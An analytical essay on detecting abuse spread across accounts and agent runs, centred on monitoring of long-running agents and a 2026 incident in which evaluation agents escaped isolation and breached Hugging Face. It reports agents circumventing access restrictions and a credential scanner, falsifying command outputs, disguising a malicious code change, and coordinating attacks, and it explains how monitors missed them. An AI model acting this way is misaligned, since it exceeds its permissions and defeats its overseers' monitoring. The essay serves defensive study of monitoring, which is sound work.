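This design would probably have missed the distillation campaigns. Their prompts would have formed tight clusters, but with suspicion scores so close to zero that even their sum wouldn't reach the threshold. A team looking for distillation should instead count the prompts in each cluster, then check whether the accounts behind them also share payment details or timing. Volume alone would flag every popular app that sends a template prompt.

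### When nothing links the accounts

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied attackers whose accounts share no visible trait. They built 91 harmful programming tasks from 365 innocent-looking requests and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten policies they tested either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks.

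A smarter model wouldn't fix this, because the attacker and the harmless programmer ask for the same thing. They differ only in that the attacker later combines the answers somewhere the provider can't see. One policy, given perfect information about what each request provided, stopped every attack by treating all users as a single person, but it also blocked 22% of the matching harmless requests.

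How bad that is depends on how common such requests are, which the study can't show because its tasks and traffic are artificial. If they make up 1% of a service's traffic, the policy blocks about 2,200 harmless requests in every million. Those blocks would fall mostly on programmers whose legitimate work needs the same pieces of code.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs either evidence from outside the conversation, such as verified identities or payment details, or a real cost for opening new accounts. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI companies might eventually borrow the identity checks that banks use. Anthropic's stricter checks on education and start-up accounts are a small step in this direction. Such checks also keep out some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous or who lack the right documents.

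### False links and stored conversations

Linking accounts by shared traits creates its own base-rate problem, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching on some combination of payment, timing and prompts, the team will find about 500 false links.

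A network of 20,000 accounts contains about 200 million pairs of related accounts. Even if only 1% of those pairs match, the 2 million matches far outnumber 500 coincidental ones. An abuser with five accounts has only ten pairs, which are easy to miss among the same 500. A method that exposes a huge reseller may therefore be nearly useless against one careful person.

A false link can also do more harm than a false flag, because innocent users can be punished for someone else's behaviour. For example, a university might pay for 300 student accounts with one card, and the students might all submit the same assignment on the same evening. If one student tries a jailbreak, a rule that bans linked accounts would ban the whole class. It is safer to use links only to decide which accounts to review together, and to require evidence against each account before banning it.

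All these methods also require the company to keep records for longer. A company that monitors single conversations can discard its monitoring records when each one ends, but monitoring an account requires weeks of history, and linking accounts requires many people's histories in one place. Anthropic rightly restricts access to its summaries as strictly as to the original conversations, because a summary of someone's requests can reveal as much as the requests themselves.

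The running sum needs the least data, because it stores only one number per user. A company could delete conversations after a week and still detect the slow abuser after 26 days, but the analyst reviewing the alert would have only the last week's conversations to judge it by.

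## Harm spread over many steps: OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

A company that watches its own agents doesn't have to guess which accounts belong together, and it can keep complete records without storing customers' conversations. OpenAI had both advantages in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI still took nine days to trace the attack to its agents, although its staff had seen warning signs three times before the attack began.

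### From single actions to whole runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company changed how it monitors agents in internal use. Staff were testing a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then followed the public instructions and posted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions.

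In another task, the model searched for other systems' private solutions. A scanner stopped it after detecting a login credential, and the model then took several steps to get the credential past the scanner. OpenAI says each step could look acceptable on its own. But the model had written, to the user and in its reasoning, that it meant to get around the scanner, so a monitor that read the whole run would have had clear evidence of its purpose.

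Checks on single actions also interrupt long runs too often if a person has to rule on each block. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a run of 500 harmless actions has an 87% chance of at least one false block.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that checks the whole run so far for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue. The user knows best what they asked for, but they also want the job finished and may wrongly let a dangerous run continue. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

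False alarms remain a problem because the monitor has to judge each run repeatedly as it grows. Suppose it judges a two-day run every ten minutes, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. If the 288 verdicts were independent, the monitor would interrupt a quarter of harmless runs. The real share would be lower, because successive verdicts draw on nearly the same evidence. OpenAI says its first version was cautious and that it has since tuned the monitor to interrupt people less often, but it gives no false-alarm rate.

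OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, though the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It doesn't give the number of cases or the share caught. OpenAI had also used observed failures to design its new evaluations and safeguards, so the replay provides little evidence about unfamiliar failures, which were also the weak point of Canale's pipeline.

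The low grades are questionable too. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to enter other employees' machines, and failed. Both cases are low in severity if graded by what happened. Grading them by what the model attempted would have made them more severe and given a more useful warning, since the next attempt might succeed.

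### The signals before and after the attack

The attack on Hugging Face came from a different kind of use. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

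The table lists the signals described in the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Signal | Alert | Who saw it, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent used a message board and reached the internet against the rules | None reported | An internal team noticed; the report gives no response |
| 26 May | Other agents wrote files to Hugging Face through a permitted gateway | Logged; no alert reported | Nobody at the time, as far as the report shows |
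| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | Yes | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found a message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared service had failed under heavy agent traffic | Yes | Responders found that agents had administrator access, and took the service offline |
| 6 July | Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed | None reported | No response reported |
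| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None reported | No response reported |
| 9 July | Network controls refused an agent's outside connection | None reported | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | None reported at OpenAI | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | An internal service's accounts made unusual requests | Yes | Responders traced them to ExploitGym and began stopping it |
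| 20 July | Files that agents had stored outside contained Hugging Face credentials | Found by investigators | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared evidence |

Responders may have discovered the 5 July compromise only because the service broke. OpenAI's report says in its main text that a monitoring system raised an alert that day, but says in its list of events that responders noticed the unusual activity while restoring the service. Agents had held administrator access since 26 June.

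OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face largely by accident. It had contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its own data. The alert two days later concerned actions that agents had taken against OpenAI's systems, separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found an outside account that agents had used for storage, with Hugging Face credentials among the files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and OpenAI's report doesn't explain why they didn't make the connection when they were in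 contact on 17 July.

### What held the warnings back

OpenAI's report gives no severity grade or numerical threshold for any of these alerts, so outsiders can't tell whether a grade or threshold delayed the response. Both alerts before the attack reached people. The on-call staff who saw the first alert let the test continue, and OpenAI doesn't say why. Once they had traced the scan to a hacking test, where some hacking is expected, they may have thought it harmless. That would be a natural mistake, but this explanation is an inference from the sequence of events.

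If they did reason that way, the test explained the source of the traffic but didn't make it acceptable. Responders had found a network scan, a message board that shouldn't have existed and a shared service that agents were using to reach other parts of the network. These were different kinds of unexpected event from one evaluation, so even a strict rule requiring a combination of such events would have escalated them.

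The June responders' findings also didn't reach the people who needed them. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. They repaired a compromised service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. They might have kept the test closed if ExploitGym had come with a record of every earlier alert and what responders had found. The team that noticed an agent breaking the rules in May could have added to it. OpenAI doesn't name that team in its report or say whether it told the security staff.

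The report mentions no alerts between 6 and 13 July, and it doesn't specify whether the detectors missed the activity or the system recorded it without telling anyone. The failed connections are the most troubling entries because a refused connection, like a blocked jailbreak, shows that somebody is trying to get through. Agents reached the internet about 35 hours after the three failures on 6 July.

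OpenAI's assumption about where the risk lay limited what it could detect. It already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it used them mainly on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the most dangerous uses. It didn't monitor every run with tools, and these evaluations were among those it left out. On 20 July, the day it traced the attack, OpenAI published its post on long-running models, in which it reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the model. That statement was about a monitored deployment and didn't cover the unmonitored tests that the attack came from.

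### The new monitor and its 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging concerning activity. The whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

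The later stages have to discard nearly everything the first stage flags. Suppose 20,000 agents each produce 5 million tokens, and the first stage raises one false flag per 10 million tokens, or 10,000 in total. If the investigators dismissed 99% of these, people would still receive 100 false alerts. OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts this monitor raises at each stage.

OpenAI has described only the highest grade in detail. If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers. Grades for other behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents, were still in development when the technical report came out.

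This rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords and keys, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A 30-minute limit would have paused the test by 12:33, before the agents read these secrets. However, the alert came from an ordinary security tool that detected unusual requests, and OpenAI doesn't say whether such an alert would now receive the highest grade.

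The word "conclusively" makes the rule likely to produce many pauses. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and still had unanswered questions about what the agents had done. Nobody will settle a case like that in half an hour. Frequent pauses are appropriate for a dangerous test, but each one delays research, and a company could reduce their number without changing the rule by narrowing its definition of a critical boundary.

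OpenAI claims that the new monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It doesn't say which activity would have triggered the page, or how often the monitor pages people about harmless runs. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer it offers to customers, which checks risky actions one at a time, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. Many of the individual actions were alarming enough that a monitor didn't need to see whole runs to catch this attack, but OpenAI had left that reviewer out of the tests.

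A monitor that follows only one agent can also miss harm split among several, much as abuse can be split among accounts. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for others to use, so the theft and the break-in could appear in different agents' records. In this case, the agents' own records often showed what they were doing. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task but joined anyway, and their reasoning explicitly mentioned the other agents.

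METR's experience is also a reason to be cautious about automated investigators. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse about 1,300 agent records. The model often took the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had made a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it an innocent description. The first review didn't make the deception clear. A second review suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. An investigator that accepts other agents' approval as an excuse could close a serious alert.

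A monitor that judges whole runs needs accurate records, and these may not be fully reliable. METR found falsified command outputs in about 7% of the records it reviewed, though the falsifications all appeared to be small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs.

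### Questions outsiders still have

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Better detectors would help only with the warnings it missed. Advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought the industry still had wider questions to answer about which standards, controls and governance to adopt.

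No outsider has published a check of how OpenAI handled the alerts. OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs from METR's review. Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later. Neither period includes May, when a team noticed something, or the alert of 19 July. METR had unusually good access to the agents' reasoning, so its account of their behaviour is much better supported than anyone's account of the staff's decisions.

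### Alerting on any outside contact

OpenAI could have used a simpler alert that triggers the first time a test contacts an outside system when it never should. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, about three days before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems. This alert doesn't require reading the agent's reasoning or recognising an attack.

The rule works because harmless tests rarely contact anything outside. Suppose a company runs 20,000 sealed tests a day, and configuration mistakes let one harmless test in 1,000 make outside contact. If the rule catches every escape, an alert multiplies the odds of an escape by 1,000. The 20 false alerts take a little over three hours a day to read, at ten minutes each. They are also useful, because a sealed test that can reach the internet needs fixing even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

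The same rule would be impractical for ordinary work. At the company in the Rule of Two example, where 60% of 10,000 daily runs read outside content, it would raise 6,000 alerts a day, which would take 1,000 hours to read. The odds of abuse in a flagged run would be only 1.7 times those in an average run. Ordinary work needs a narrower boundary, like the one that would have caught EchoLeak.

Failed attempts at contact need different treatment from successful ones, even in a sealed test. By 20 July, the storage area that held the main message board contained about 20 million entries, of which only about 1.2 million belonged to messages and shared files. From a sample, METR judged that over 90% of the rest were related to cheating, many of them attempts to reach web addresses connected with the tests. Sending one alert per attempt could have produced millions of alerts. Grouping the attempts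 by evaluation would have produced one alert with a very large count, and any successful contact could still have paged someone at once.

Whether something "should never happen" also depends on the particular test. OpenAI's research environment let some runs use the web through a gateway and gave others no access, so the rule needs a current list of what each run may do. The rule also has to cover traffic from every shared service that a sealed test can use, because such a service may have its own outside connections. For runs with permitted web access, a company could alert when an agent logs in with a credential that nobody gave it. Agents did this on Hugging Face as early as 13 May, and few legitimate tests would need to.

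None of this would have helped if on-call staff had again decided that the test could continue. A successful contact should therefore pause a sealed test automatically, and the test should restart only with a person's approval. If a day's pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and lost work, and would prevent a breach that would cost another company $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of that breach is above 1%. A company can't pause a service its customers depend on so freely, but an evaluation can usually wait until the next day.
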